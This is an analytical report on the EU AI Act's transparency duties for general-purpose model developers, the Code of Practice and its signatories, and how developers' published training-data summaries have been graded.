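In April 2026 the European Commission listed 28 full signatories to the Code. Eight have since disappeared from the list, all little-known: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing. AI Studio Delta has joined. The Commission's page gives no reasons for the changes. The Code helps companies meet duties that apply only to developers of general-purpose models, so some of the eight may have left because they don't develop one.

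Which leading developers have signed the code matters more than the total number of signatories. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the whole code, and xAI has signed one chapter. Meta has not signed, nor have the large Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

### What the AI Office could do in four cases

xAI signed the chapter on safety and security in the summer of 2025, while calling the Code's copyright rules an overreach. The Act does not provide for this choice. Article 56(7) allows the reverse, letting providers of models without systemic risk limit themselves to the Article 53 duties. The Commission accepted xAI's signature anyway, on the principle that a provider which opts out of a chapter loses the benefits of that chapter.

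The AI Office can check xAI's safety compliance against the Code, as it would OpenAI's. For documentation and copyright, xAI "will have to demonstrate compliance" through "alternative adequate means", and the Office can ask for a gap analysis and demand documents. If xAI had no copyright policy, the Commission could fine it under Article 101, as it could a full signatory. Every provider has to fill in the same training-data summary template, whether or not it signed the Code, because the AI Office wrote the template and kept it out of the Code.

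Meta did not sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, the company's chief global affairs officer, announced the decision in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta later signed the code on marking AI-generated content, so it does not oppose codes in general.

The AI Office can't penalise Meta for refusing to sign the code. It can expect Meta to report how it intends to comply, and the European Commission has set up a procedure for submitting such reports, alongside the procedures for signatories' safety frameworks. The Office can also ask more questions and request access to Meta's models. Like any other provider, Meta could be fined only on one of the grounds in Article 101.

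Making its best models open would probably not reduce Meta's duties either. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that the company released Muse Wonder in October 2026 without saying whether it would publish the parameters. Meta claims that the model matches ChatGPT and Claude on coding and professional work. A model that good very probably has systemic risk, which would rule out the open-source exemption.

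If a customer building a recruitment tool asked Quillon, a signatory, for more information on Q1's error rates, and Quillon took two months to answer instead of 14 days, it would break the Code but not necessarily the Act, which has no such deadline. Article 101 allows fines for infringing "the relevant provisions of this Regulation", not for infringing the Code. The AI Office could ask Quillon to explain the delay and could look more closely at its other commitments. To fine Quillon, the Commission would have to show that the delay left the customer without the "good understanding" of the model that Article 53(1)(b) requires.

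The result would be different if Quillon had promised to test Q1 for dangerous capabilities and then skipped the tests. Article 55 of the Act requires model evaluation, so the company would have broken both the Act and the Code, and the Commission could fine it for breaking the Act. It would also have lost its best evidence of compliance. The Commission's FAQ describes how a signatory can leave the Code but mentions no procedure for expelling one.

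A rival of Quillon's that refused to sign the Code but ran the same tests, kept the same records and reduced the same risks would still comply with the Act, which requires "adequate" means of compliance but does not require them to match the Code. The AI Office could demand a fuller explanation from the rival than from Quillon, and might make further requests. Once the rival had shown that its safeguards worked, the Commission would have no infringement to fine. If the Commission later fined the rival for some other lapse, it would have no Code commitments to weigh in the rival's favour, but it would still have to keep the fine proportionate.

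Quillon and its rival behave identically, but only one of them appears on the Commission's list, so a signature is weak evidence about conduct. To find any additional effect of signing, one would have to compare a company's conduct before and after it signed, or compare the company with similar ones that didn't sign.

### How the Code was drafted

Neither the Parliament nor the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had proposed codes of practice in its version of the Act. The idea entered the text during the final closed-door negotiations. It apparently came from a paper that France, Germany and Italy circulated in November 2023. In it, the three governments opposed untested rules for these models and proposed making developers regulate themselves.

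The AI Office invited participants to help draft the code on 30 July 2024. Its consultation drew 427 submissions, and nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting that autumn. Thirteen independent experts, mostly specialists in computer science and AI governance, wrote the text as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. The AI Office chose them and gave them legal advice but did not pay them. *Recital 116* of the Act mentions experts only as people whom the Office could consult, so the Office gave them a much larger part than the Act had foreseen. The committees that write harmonised standards work by consensus, whereas the chairs could adopt rules that most participants opposed, and sometimes did so.

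| Version | Date | Form |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 36 pages of measures and sub-measures, with a separate part classifying systemic risks |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 66 pages of commitments, measures and performance indicators, with the parts on systemic risk merged into one |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | Four documents with 18 commitments, 16 of them for models with systemic risk |
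| Final version | 10 July 2025 | Three separate chapters with 12 commitments, 10 of them for models with systemic risk |

In a note in the second draft, the AI Office suggested that some of the material on what counts as systemic risk might belong in Commission guidelines. The working groups' parts also grew less alike. By the third draft, the transparency part had its documentation form, two law professors had written the copyright part in dense legal prose, and the safety part had grown to 61 pages with its own drawings and glossary. The Office had planned to appoint someone to keep the groups consistent but never did. The final split into separately written chapters made it much easier for xAI to sign just one.

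The chairs asked participants for written comments on the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) by 30 March. The next public version was the final one, published in July, more than two months after the legal deadline of 2 May. It had 10 safety commitments, down from 16 in the third draft. The lower number alone doesn't show that the text became weaker, since drafters can merge commitments without dropping anything. But outsiders had no intermediate draft to help them follow the changes, and until July 2030 the chairs need the AI Office's permission to disclose details of the drafting.

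### Industry influence and overreach

*The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing for the European Parliament, describes the Code as the subject of "heated discussions". It drew criticism from both sides.

Some complained that developers had too much influence over the Code. The AI Office invited developers to dedicated workshops with the chairs, while everyone else, including civil society groups and academics, met the chairs at four plenary sessions where only a few people could speak. Defenders of the process point to Article 56(3), under which the AI Office may invite providers "to participate in the drawing-up" of codes, while other groups "may support the process". They add that providers know the technology best and are the only ones who have to carry out the Code, and that the chairs were free to meet anyone else who asked.

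This defence shows that the workshops were lawful, but they could still have influenced the text. Twenty-six companies signed within three weeks of publication, which suggests that the Code contained little they found unacceptable, though they didn't necessarily get everything they wanted. The members of the European Parliament who had led work on the Act complained of intense lobbying but concluded that the final text kept its core protections. Meta refused to sign, which also suggests that at least one large developer found the Code demanding.

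Other critics, including Meta, argued that the Code goes beyond what the Act requires. In *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Andrews connects the Commission's promise of less paperwork for signatories with companies' wider complaint that the EU's digital rules are too burdensome. The official reply, quoted by Paul, Weiss, is that the Code helps providers meet existing obligations "without creating new ones, extending existing ones, or imposing additional burdens".

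The reply is correct about the law, since nobody has to sign and a signatory can't be fined merely for missing the 14-day deadline. Its claim about burdens is harder to accept, because Article 53 contains no such deadline, and the suggested gap analysis would have companies that chose not to sign compare their measures with the Code anyway. Before July 2026, critics could also point out that the Commission might give the Code general validity and perhaps remove every alternative. The Omnibus ended that possibility, so a developer that thinks the Code goes too far can now stay out of it without that risk.

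## The argument that disclosure changes conduct

A developer can meet a disclosure duty without changing its model, so any effect on the model has to come from how other people use the information. Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, studied eighteen disclosure policies, from restaurant hygiene grades to corporate accounts, and called this process an "action cycle". A law makes a company release information. Customers, investors or campaigners use it and change their behaviour, and the company notices and adjusts its own.

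A policy can change behavior without achieving its purpose. For example, a shopper might respond to a nutrition label by switching to cookies with less sugar but more saturated fat, and be no healthier. Similarly, the AI Act could cause a lot of activity at AI companies without making any model safer.

Applied to Chapter V, the cycle depends on five premises.

| Premise | What would count against it |
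|---|---|
| The duty produces disclosure | Developers leave out required documents even when they can be fined, or had already published the same things before the duty began |
| What developers disclose is true and usable | Tests, leaks or court cases contradict the documents, or readers can't answer practical questions with them |
| Someone with power over the developer reads it | Officials don't request the documentation, and customers and rightsholders never refer to what they receive |
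| The reader's response costs or benefits the developer | Developers that disclose bad practices keep their customers and face no legal trouble |
| The developer changes its conduct and not only the document | The documents improve while the testing, data and safeguards stay the same |

All five premises have to hold, and Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) argue in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* that this is a basic weakness of the technique. They write that success takes "an impossibly long series of unlikely achievements" by lawmakers, companies and readers. If each premise had an independent 80 per cent chance of holding, all five would hold only about a third of the time. Ben-Shahar (2014) says more bluntly in *More Than You Wanted to Know* that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

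*Defending Disclosure*, in The Regulatory Review, replies that the two authors overreach and ignore many cases where disclosure seems to work. They concede one such case themselves, the hygiene grades in Los Angeles restaurant windows. The Act also gives disclosure several chances to work, because different readers get different documents. If officials, business customers and rightsholders each had an independent one-in-three chance of changing a developer's conduct, at least one would succeed about 70 per cent of the time. The true figure is probably lower, since a developer that hides something from one reader will often hide it from the others.

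Ben-Shahar and Schneider also wrote mostly about borrowers, patients and consumers, who face an unfamiliar choice with little help. They say disclosure fails because it tries to solve problems by "informing unsophisticated decision makers", and they accept that people who make a decision regularly become expert at it. The AI Office's officials, companies that buy models and publishers' lawyers read technical documents as part of their jobs. The objection therefore applies less strongly to Chapter V than to the small print on a loan.

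### Unravelling, or why silence looks bad

If developers would have published the same information anyway, the duty to disclose it has no additional effect. Two economists showed in 1981 that, under certain conditions, sellers disclose everything voluntarily.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller whose boxes hold up to 100 apples. The seller may leave a box unlabelled but can't lie. A buyer who sees no label should conclude the box is empty, because a seller with three apples in it would have written "at least three". Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but not misstate them. The buyer assumes anything withheld is unfavourable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything.

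Economists call this unravelling. Suppose five developers score 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 on a safety test. Customers pay €1 for each point they expect a model to have, and they assume that a developer that doesn't publish its score has the average score of all those that don't.

| Scores of the silent developers | What customers pay a silent developer | Who gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 90, 70, 50, 30, 10 | €50 | The developers with 90 and 70 |
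| 50, 30, 10 | €30 | The developer with 50 |
| 30, 10 | €20 | The developer with 30 |
| 10 | €10 | Nobody |

At the end only the worst developer is silent, and customers know its score anyway.

Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, list eight assumptions behind this result. Few of them describe the market for AI models.

| Assumption | AI models |
|---|---|
| Quality has a single dimension | A model can be excellent at coding and also easy to misuse |
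| Sellers know their own quality | Testing is expensive, and some capabilities become clear only in use |
| Disclosure costs nothing | It can reveal trade secrets or give a rightsholder evidence for a lawsuit |
| Sellers don't act strategically towards rivals | A few large developers compete at the frontier |
| Buyers will pay for any improvement | They pay for capability, but less reliably for safety |
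| Buyers all want the same thing | A bank and a student have different needs |
| Buyers draw the right conclusion from silence | Some large customers may, but most users never look |
| Everyone knows the range of quality on offer | Developers test in different ways, so outsiders can't easily compare them |

Even a moderate cost of publishing stops the unravelling early. If publishing a score cost €25 in the example, the developers with 90 and 70 would still publish. The developer with 50 would have €25 left after publishing but would get €30 by staying silent, so the three lowest scores would remain secret. Silence is also harder to interpret if some developers never ran the test, because customers can't tell a developer hiding a 10 from one with no score.

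The assumption about what buyers will pay for probably matters most. A company choosing a coding assistant will pay for fewer bugs. It has much less reason to pay to reduce the risk that a stranger will use the same model in a cyberattack, because someone else would suffer the damage. If customers paid nothing for safety points, no developer in the example would gain by publishing. Developers would therefore be likely to advertise capabilities freely and say less about dangers. Dranove and Jin make a related point about cigarettes. No manufacturer wanted to discuss long-term harm, even if its own brand was less harmful, because the information would have hurt sales of all cigarettes.

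Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the facts, and finds an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the most favourable ones. A developer that chooses which benchmark scores go into a launch announcement is in a similar position to the salesman. A mandatory template helps because the developer no longer picks the topics, and readers can see when a field is blank. But the Act's public template covers training data, so it does not prevent selective reporting of safety tests.

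### When complying pays

Since unravelling is unlikely to bring out the unflattering facts, the duty itself has to. A developer that cares only about money will comply if:

cost of complying < chance of a penalty × penalty + expected loss of reputation and custom

The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or €15 million for companies with a turnover below €500 million.

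Suppose that Quillon, the invented Lisbon company, has a turnover of €2 billion and so faces a maximum fine of €60 million. It expects to be fined the maximum for skipping safety tests and €20 million for a gap in its paperwork. It puts the chance of a fine at 10 per cent in each case. These figures and those in the table are invented.

| Decision | Cost of complying | Chance × penalty | Loss of reputation and custom | Does complying pay? |
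|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the technical documentation | €1 million | €2 million | €1 million | Yes, 1 < 3 |
| Name a dataset that could lead to a copyright claim | €10 million | €2 million | €1 million | No, 10 > 3 |
| Delay a launch by three months to finish safety tests | €40 million | €6 million | €10 million | No, 40 > 16 |

Quillon writes the routine documentation but has a financial reason to leave out the dataset that rightsholders would most like to know about. Naming the dataset would pay only if the chance of a fine exceeded 45 per cent, and the delay would pay only if it exceeded 50 per cent.

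A smaller developer faces stronger pressure. A company with a turnover of €100 million would face a maximum fine of €15 million, which is 15 per cent of its turnover. Suppose the delay would cost it €2 million and the loss of reputation and customers €0.5 million, both one-twentieth of Quillon's figures. The delay would then be worth its cost if the chance of the maximum fine exceeded 10 per cent. In practice, the requirement that fines be proportionate would reduce this difference between smaller and larger developers.

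The condition leaves out some reasons to comply. Many people follow the law because it is the law, and a developer's engineers may want to run the tests anyway. The AI Office can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market, which could cost a large developer far more than the fine. Still, the condition explains why a developer might reliably produce cheap documents and resist expensive disclosures. It also shows that before the Commission gained the power to impose fines in August 2026, only reputation, custom or the prospect of later enforcement could motivate developers to comply.

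### Truth and usefulness

Companies have many ways to formally comply with a disclosure rule without revealing what they want to hide. Ben-Shahar and Schneider describe health plans that had to reveal how they paid their doctors. Almost none mentioned that the payments might affect treatment. More often, they presented them as rewards for better care. The Act leaves room for this too, because it uses phrases like "good understanding" and "sufficiently detailed" without specifying how much is enough.

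The Commission has better means of checking than most readers of mandatory disclosures. It can fine a provider for a misleading reply and demand access to the model to evaluate it. These powers bring the Act closer to Grossman's assumption that a seller can't lie because the buyer can check. The weight of a diamond is one of his examples of an easily checked claim, whereas a doctor's claim to be the best in the world at treating ulcers is too vague to check easily. Similarly, a developer's figure for training computation is easier to check than its account of why it chose a particular design.

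Accurate disclosure can still be useless because, according to Fung and colleagues, people act on information only if it helps them reach their own goals, fits the way they already make decisions and is easy enough to understand. Often the information comes too late. American employers must give 60 days' notice of a plant closure, but by then they have already made the decision. A training-data summary also comes late, when the model goes on the market. A publisher that finds its website listed can block the crawler or sue, but the developer has already trained on the articles.

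AI developers can at least react quickly. Fung and colleagues note that carmakers can't respond promptly to a bad rollover rating because designing a car often takes three to four years. AI companies release new models much more often, so a complaint about one model can influence the next.

### Readers with power

Disclosure can change conduct even if only a few experts read the documents, though sceptics doubt that anyone will. In the United States, environmental groups turned factory-by-factory pollution data into searchable websites, and community organisations used mortgage data to negotiate with banks, although most residents and borrowers never opened the original data.

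The greater difficulty with Chapter V is that the people with the most power over developers don't automatically get the most useful information. The AI Office has to ask for the technical documentation, and business customers aren't entitled to test results.

Disclosure may change developers' conduct even before anyone reads the documents. Fung and colleagues point out that managers sometimes try to predict how customers or investors will react, and make improvements before anyone demands them. This works as long as a developer thinks that someone might read the document and object. If the AI Office requested documentation from a few developers each year, without announcing which, it could therefore influence many more.

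The reader's objection also has to matter to the developer. A factory loses nothing when neighbours move away because of its pollution, so it has little reason to care. A developer can ignore an annoyed author more easily than a court order or a bank that cancels its contract. Customers have influence only if they have a better alternative. A hygiene grade is of little use in a town with one restaurant, and a buyer gains little from learning that a model is poorly tested if every rival is equally bad.

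Developers must also be able to tell why they are losing customers. Fung and colleagues imagine a food company that blames falling cereal sales on a competitor's advertising when shoppers are reacting to the sugar content. The reasons should be easier to learn from large business customers, who can state them when they negotiate a contract, than from millions of individual users.

Disclosure can also bring rewards. Many large food manufacturers came to favour nutrition labels because the labels made their healthier products look good. A careful AI developer could similarly want its rivals to publish test results, so that customers can compare them with its own.

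### Changing the model or changing the document

A company can nearly always change a document more cheaply than it can change what the document describes. Fung and colleagues report that some companies achieved "paper reductions" in pollution by changing how they estimated it. Dranove and Jin warn that companies required to disclose one aspect of quality may invest in that aspect and cut back on others. For instance, an AI developer could train its model to do well on the tests it reports and neglect dangers that those tests don't cover.

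Under the compliance condition, developers of ordinary models have little incentive to improve their practices. If a developer has accurately described its poor data filtering, its only financial reason to buy better filters is the expected loss of reputation and customers.

Disclosure has a stronger effect when developers also have conduct duties. An official who reads the model report for a model with systemic risk may notice that the developer skipped a test, so reporting raises the chance of a fine for breaking Article 55. If it raised that chance from 10 to 60 per cent for Quillon, skipping the tests would cost the company €46 million on average (0.6 × 60 + 10), and the €40 million delay would be cheaper.

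Disclosure can also change a company's conduct from the inside, even if no outsider reads what it discloses. When American law required chief executives to sign their companies' pollution reports, some said this made them focus on total pollution for the first time. An AI developer that has to report its energy use must first measure it, and someone at the company may then decide it is too high. Managers who already wanted a change can cite the disclosure requirement when arguing for it.

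Ben-Shahar and Schneider also worry that disclosure rules crowd out better ones, because lawmakers can consider the problem solved and avoid the harder, more controversial work of regulating conduct. This didn't happen with the most capable models, for which the EU adopted both conduct and disclosure duties. The concern is more plausible for ordinary models, where the duties mostly concern documents, apart from the copyright policy.

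### A reason to test less

A developer can't report a danger it hasn't discovered. Dranove and Jin cite Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) and Shavell (1994) as showing that mandatory disclosure can reduce the collection of information when it is costly to acquire. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to disclose all the findings.

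A duty to report bad results can discourage an AI developer from running a safety test, as an invented example shows. The test costs €1 million. It has an 80 per cent chance of a good result, which would bring in €3 million of extra sales, and a 20 per cent chance of a bad one. If the developer can keep a bad result quiet, the test earns it €1.4 million on average (0.8 × 3 − 1). If it must report a bad result and delay the model at a cost of €30 million, it loses €4.6 million on average by testing (1.4 − 0.2 × 30).

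The calculation ignores the harm that an undiscovered danger could do. A developer that expects to pay for an accident has a reason to test anyway. But legal liability can discourage openness. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) warned that organisations may have strong reasons to suppress what they know about a risk they can't yet solve, unless they are protected from the legal or reputational consequences of revealing it. They also supported sharing general insights widely and giving the details only to trusted technical bodies.

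The Act contains versions of both remedies. Officials must keep what they receive confidential, and Article 55 makes evaluation compulsory for models with systemic risk, so their developers can't refuse to test, though they can still choose easy tests. Developers of less capable models have no general duty to evaluate, and some have a reason to avoid learning too much about what their models can do, because the Commission can designate a model below the 10^25 threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities are high enough. If disclosure is discouraging tests, developers should be running fewer or less demanding ones than before the duties began, or delaying them until after release.

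### Signing as reassurance and as a signal

A voluntary code may also change developers' conduct by changing what they believe about each other. Suppose Quillon wants to test its models thoroughly but fears that a rival will test less and release first. The table gives Quillon's profit in millions of euros, again with invented figures.

| | Rival tests thoroughly | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
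| Quillon tests thoroughly | 4 | 1 |
| Quillon cuts corners | 3 | 2 |

Quillon does best by doing the same as its rival, so it will test thoroughly if it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to do so too. Game theorists call this an assurance game. If both companies sign the Code and each believes the other intends to follow it, being careful is in both companies' interest, even if no one is fined.

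The reassurance fails if cutting corners is too profitable. If Quillon could earn 5 instead of 3 by cutting corners while its rival was careful, it would cut corners whatever it expected the rival to do. Only a penalty or losing customers would stop it. Being first with a better model can be worth a great deal, so some developers may well be in this position. Signatories also send their model reports to the AI Office rather than to each other, so they have to trust the office to check them. They also know that some strong competitors, including Meta and DeepSeek, haven't signed.

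Signing the Code might also show customers which developers are careful. The idea comes from the economist Michael Spence, who, in Milgrom's summary, treated higher education as a way for talented workers to signal their talent to employers. The signal works if it is harder for less talented people to send. Suppose signing the Code is worth €5 million to any developer, in extra customers and lighter supervision. A careful developer already does most of what the Code requires and would spend €1 million on the rest, while a careless one would spend €10 million. Only the careful developer signs, so customers can infer from its signature that it is careful.

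If the careless developer can instead sign for the same €1 million and ignore its commitments without being penalised, both developers will sign, and customers will learn nothing from either signature. How much a signature reveals therefore depends on whether anyone checks that developers keep their commitments. The AI Office's leniency in the Code's first year made signing cheaper for careful and careless developers alike.

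A signature is also a crude signal, since a company either signs or doesn't. But *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2014) shows that a pass-fail certificate can leave the public better informed than exact marks. Companies that would hide a mediocre mark are willing to apply for a pass, and the extra participation can outweigh the lost detail. However, the certifier in the paper measures quality before awarding the certificate, whereas the Commission lists a company as a signatory without first testing its models or safeguards.

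## What developers have published since the duties began

Most of the documents that developers prepare under Chapter V go to officials or customers. To judge whether developers disclose anything usable, outsiders therefore have to rely on the training-data summaries and whatever else developers choose to publish.

### What developers disclosed beforehand

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored developers' openness since 2023 in the Foundation Model Transparency Index ("foundation model" means roughly what the Act calls a general-purpose model). *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 items, giving one point for each item a company disclosed about its flagship model or its own practices. The items cover the resources behind the model, such as data and computing power (34 items), the model itself (30),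 and its use (36). Seven companies filled in a report. For the other six, the researchers searched public documents, and an AI agent ran the same search in parallel. Two people scored each item independently. Companies could then dispute the result or disclose more, and the average score rose by almost 10 points in that phase.

The final average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. Some of the drop in 2025 may be due to changes in the study rather than greater secrecy. The researchers kept only nine items unchanged and made several others stricter. For example, a vague description of what a model can do used to earn a point, but now the company has to list the capabilities it deliberately trained for. The researchers also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. But some companies did stop disclosing some information. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gave figures for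 its training computation and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

Companies were especially secretive about training data. They averaged 15 per cent for disclosing its basic properties, such as size and languages, and eight of the 13 scored zero. Only IBM named its sources of licensed data, which is more than the Act's template requires.

IBM's total of 95 is the highest in the history of the index. Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66) came next, and all three sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers take on some of a model's risks and therefore want more assurance about it. The scores partly support the idea that expert buyers reward disclosure, although Amazon, which the researchers put in the same category, scored only 39.

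The eight companies that signed the Code, counting xAI, averaged about 45 points, 11 more than the five that didn't. With so few companies, the gap depends heavily on which ones are included. It shrinks to 4 points without IBM and grows to 19 without AI21 Labs, which didn't sign. The Code can't have caused much of the gap. The companies chose their flagship models in May 2025, two months before the final text came out, and Wan and colleagues believe that the Code "has not influenced the amount of transparency measured". One of them, Rishi Bommasani, helped write the Code, so he had no obvious reason to play down its influence. Wan and colleagues do expect the Act to make developers more open about training data in future, so the 2025 scores are best read as a baseline.

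### From five summaries to eighty

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the duties began, and described its training data in one sentence, which mentioned information from the public internet, from partners, and from users and human trainers. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) quotes this sentence together with short passages about Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral's new models, and notes that OpenAI and Google had published much the same for earlier versions. All three companies had signed the Code. Open Future, a think tank, had proposed a more demanding template, but the quoted passages are far shorter than even the official template requires.

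The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin then began a systematic search for summaries. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) describe using search engines and AI search tools, and checking model pages, legal pages and technical reports by hand. By 12 January 2026 they had found five documents. Four came from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and the image company Bria AI. The fifth was a file for Microsoft's Phi-4 that resembled the template, though Microsoft hadn't labelled it as a public summary.

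They found no training data summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that month that they were still working to understand the requirements, and Mistral didn't reply. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported that the Commission was questioning whether leading developers complied. In March, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) still reported no summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI.

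The situation had changed greatly by the first week of August, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines. The August figures in the table come from the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), and the December figures come from the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* page.

| Date | Summaries found | Models that lack one, in the lab's view |
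|---|---|---|
| 12 January 2026 | 5 | No count |
| 7 August 2026 | 39 | 20 |
| 2 December 2026 | 80 | 46 |

Between August and December, the number of summaries doubled and the number missing more than doubled. If each summary covered one model, the share of models with a summary would have fallen from 66 to 63 per cent.

These shares are rough. The European Commission lets one summary cover several models if the content would be the same, so some models that seem to lack a summary may be covered by another model's. For example, the lab found a summary for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. It accepts that OpenAI might not need a second summary if Sol is built on Luna, but plans to treat such models separately. The lab's list also leaves out some models that may well need a summary. Alibaba and Moonshot, two leading Chinese developers, appear neither among the companies with summaries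 nor among those without.

In August, the lab could find a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. By December, it had also found four from ByteDance and one each from Tencent and DeepSeek.

### How the lab grades a summary

Blankvoort and colleagues broke the template down into 242 questions, which they call metrics. For instance, the single field for the developer's name and contact details becomes two questions. The questions on clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness determine a summary's transparency grade, which reflects how much information the developer gives. Those on accessibility and comprehension determine its usefulness grade, which reflects whether a reader could act on that information.

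An evaluator scores each answer as 1, 0.5 or 0 and weights it by the question's importance. The evaluator averages the weighted scores within each section of the document, then across sections, and converts the result into a letter grade from A to F. A second person checks the work.

A developer with a poor grade may still have complied with the law, because the lab marks optional fields as if they were compulsory, to reward developers that fill them in. Readers may also learn little from a summary with a good grade. Bria's summary, for example, got full marks for transparency in all six sections on data because Bria trains only on licensed data, about which the template requires very little information.

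The lab also can't verify most of what developers write, because its researchers have no access to the training data. They can only compare a summary with the template and with other documents. The researchers are also not neutral about the duty. Mozilla funds the project, according to the ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab*, and employs one of the paper's three authors. The paper calls the summary "a powerful obligation" and says its authors want to support the Act's objectives.

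### The grades

By December the AI Accountability Lab had graded 64 of the 80 summaries. For transparency, 15 got an A or a B, 46 a C and three a D. The grades for usefulness were worse, with 11 summaries getting an A or a B, 26 a C, and 27 a D or an F.

Most of the good grades went to small companies, public bodies and open projects, such as the French start-up Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative and Poland's digital ministry. NVIDIA is the only very large company with a B for transparency. The table shows the results for some of the best-known developers. Its counts of summaries include those not yet graded.

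| Developer | Signed the Code? | Summaries found | Models lacking one | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20 | 1 | D to C+ | F to C |
| Anthropic | Yes | 9 | 6 | C to C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | 7 | 4 | C+ | D+ |
| Mistral | Yes | 5 | 2 | C | C |
| Google | Yes | 2 | 14 | C+ | C |
| IBM | Yes | 0 | 4 | – | – |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | 2 | 0 | C to C+ | C |
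| ByteDance | No | 4 | 0 | C | D to D+ |
| Meta | No | 3 | 0 | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek | No | 1 | 0 | D+ | D+ |

Signing the Code seems to have made little difference to whether developers publish summaries. Meta refused to sign but has published a summary for every model the lab thinks needs one, whereas the lab could find none from IBM, Writer, ServiceNow or Almawave, all of which signed the full Code. This is not very surprising, since the Act itself requires summaries, whether or not a developer has signed.

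IBM's result is odd, given its 95 points in the transparency index. The company disclosed far more about its data for the index than the Act requires, but apparently it either hadn't published the document the Act requires or had put it where the lab couldn't find it. Writer, the runner-up in the index, is in the same position.

Developers show little sign of improving their summaries with practice. OpenAI got C+ and D+ for GPT-5.2 and the same grades for GPT-6 Astra. The Swiss AI Initiative told the lab that it would fix the faults in the summary of its first Apertus model, but its transparency grade fell from A to B+ with the next version. Microsoft did improve, from a D and an F for its Phi-4 file to C+ and C for its latest image model. The Phi-4 grades were low partly because Microsoft answered one question by stating that it follows all laws on personal information.

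### What the summaries leave out

The template includes a list of crawled domain names, but in August the AI Accountability Lab reported that no developer had indicated which specific websites it crawled. Website owners therefore couldn't find out from any summary whether a developer's own crawler had collected their pages.

The lab found several other gaps that make the summaries hard to use:

- Most developers name Common Crawl but not which version of the archive they used. Each version holds different pages, so a site owner can't check whether its own are among them.
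- Some, including Mistral, don't name their crawlers, so site owners can't block them.
- Google covers whole families of models with one document, even where the lab thinks their training differed significantly.
- Microsoft writes that it "may use" a certain method to filter out illegal content, which doesn't tell the reader whether it did.
- xAI's summary for Grok mentions no measures for removing child sexual abuse material, although the template asks how developers keep out illegal content.

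The summaries were also hard to find, although developers are supposed to include them wherever they distribute the model. OpenAI had put its summary on a general help page about the Act, and the researchers say they found Google's, Anthropic's and Mistral's by accident.

The developers' omissions are probably not random. The lab noticed that none of the data sources at issue in current lawsuits appeared in any summary. Reddit, for instance, sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, and Anthropic's summaries don't list the sites it scraped. Developers have good financial reasons to omit such sources. Anthropic settled a copyright case, Bartz v. Anthropic, for $1.5 billion, as Wan and colleagues note. The maximum fine of 3 per cent of turnover would reach that amount only for a company with a turnover of at least $50 billion.

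Open Future suspects a different motive. It thinks the large developers all train on more or less the same data, everything they can get from the public web, and don't want to admit it. If so, complete summaries would contain nearly identical lists of domains. These lists wouldn't reveal any trade secrets, but they might prompt politicians to ask whether the people who wrote the material should get a share of the proceeds. Both motives could be at work, and both would lead developers to fill in the general fields and leave the lists of websites blank.

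Even a complete summary would leave some questions open. Orr points out that outsiders don't know how developers' crawlers find new pages or decide which to collect first, though research on crawlers suggests that these choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites. Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* describes a separate collection of summaries and concludes that it shows more about the state of the regulation than about the models.

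### Why the number rose

The Act must have caused some of the rise, because developers are filling in a form that the AI Office wrote for Article 53 and would otherwise have no reason to use it. Microsoft has published summaries for Phi-1 and Phi-2, two small models from 2023 that don't need one until August 2027. Summaries of old models like these account for part of the increase since August.

It is harder to tell why developers published when they did, but the timing suggests that fines mattered. Most of the large developers went months without meeting the duty, and then dozens of summaries appeared around the date when fines became possible. We would expect this pattern if developers write a cheap document as soon as the expected fine exceeds the cost of writing it.

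The developers' explanation that they needed time to understand the rules has some merit, since the AI Office published the template only nine days before the duties began. But Hugging Face and SpeakLeash, which have far less money than Google, completed it by January. Their task was easier, because a developer that trains mostly on well-known public datasets has less to compile and less to fear from rightsholders.

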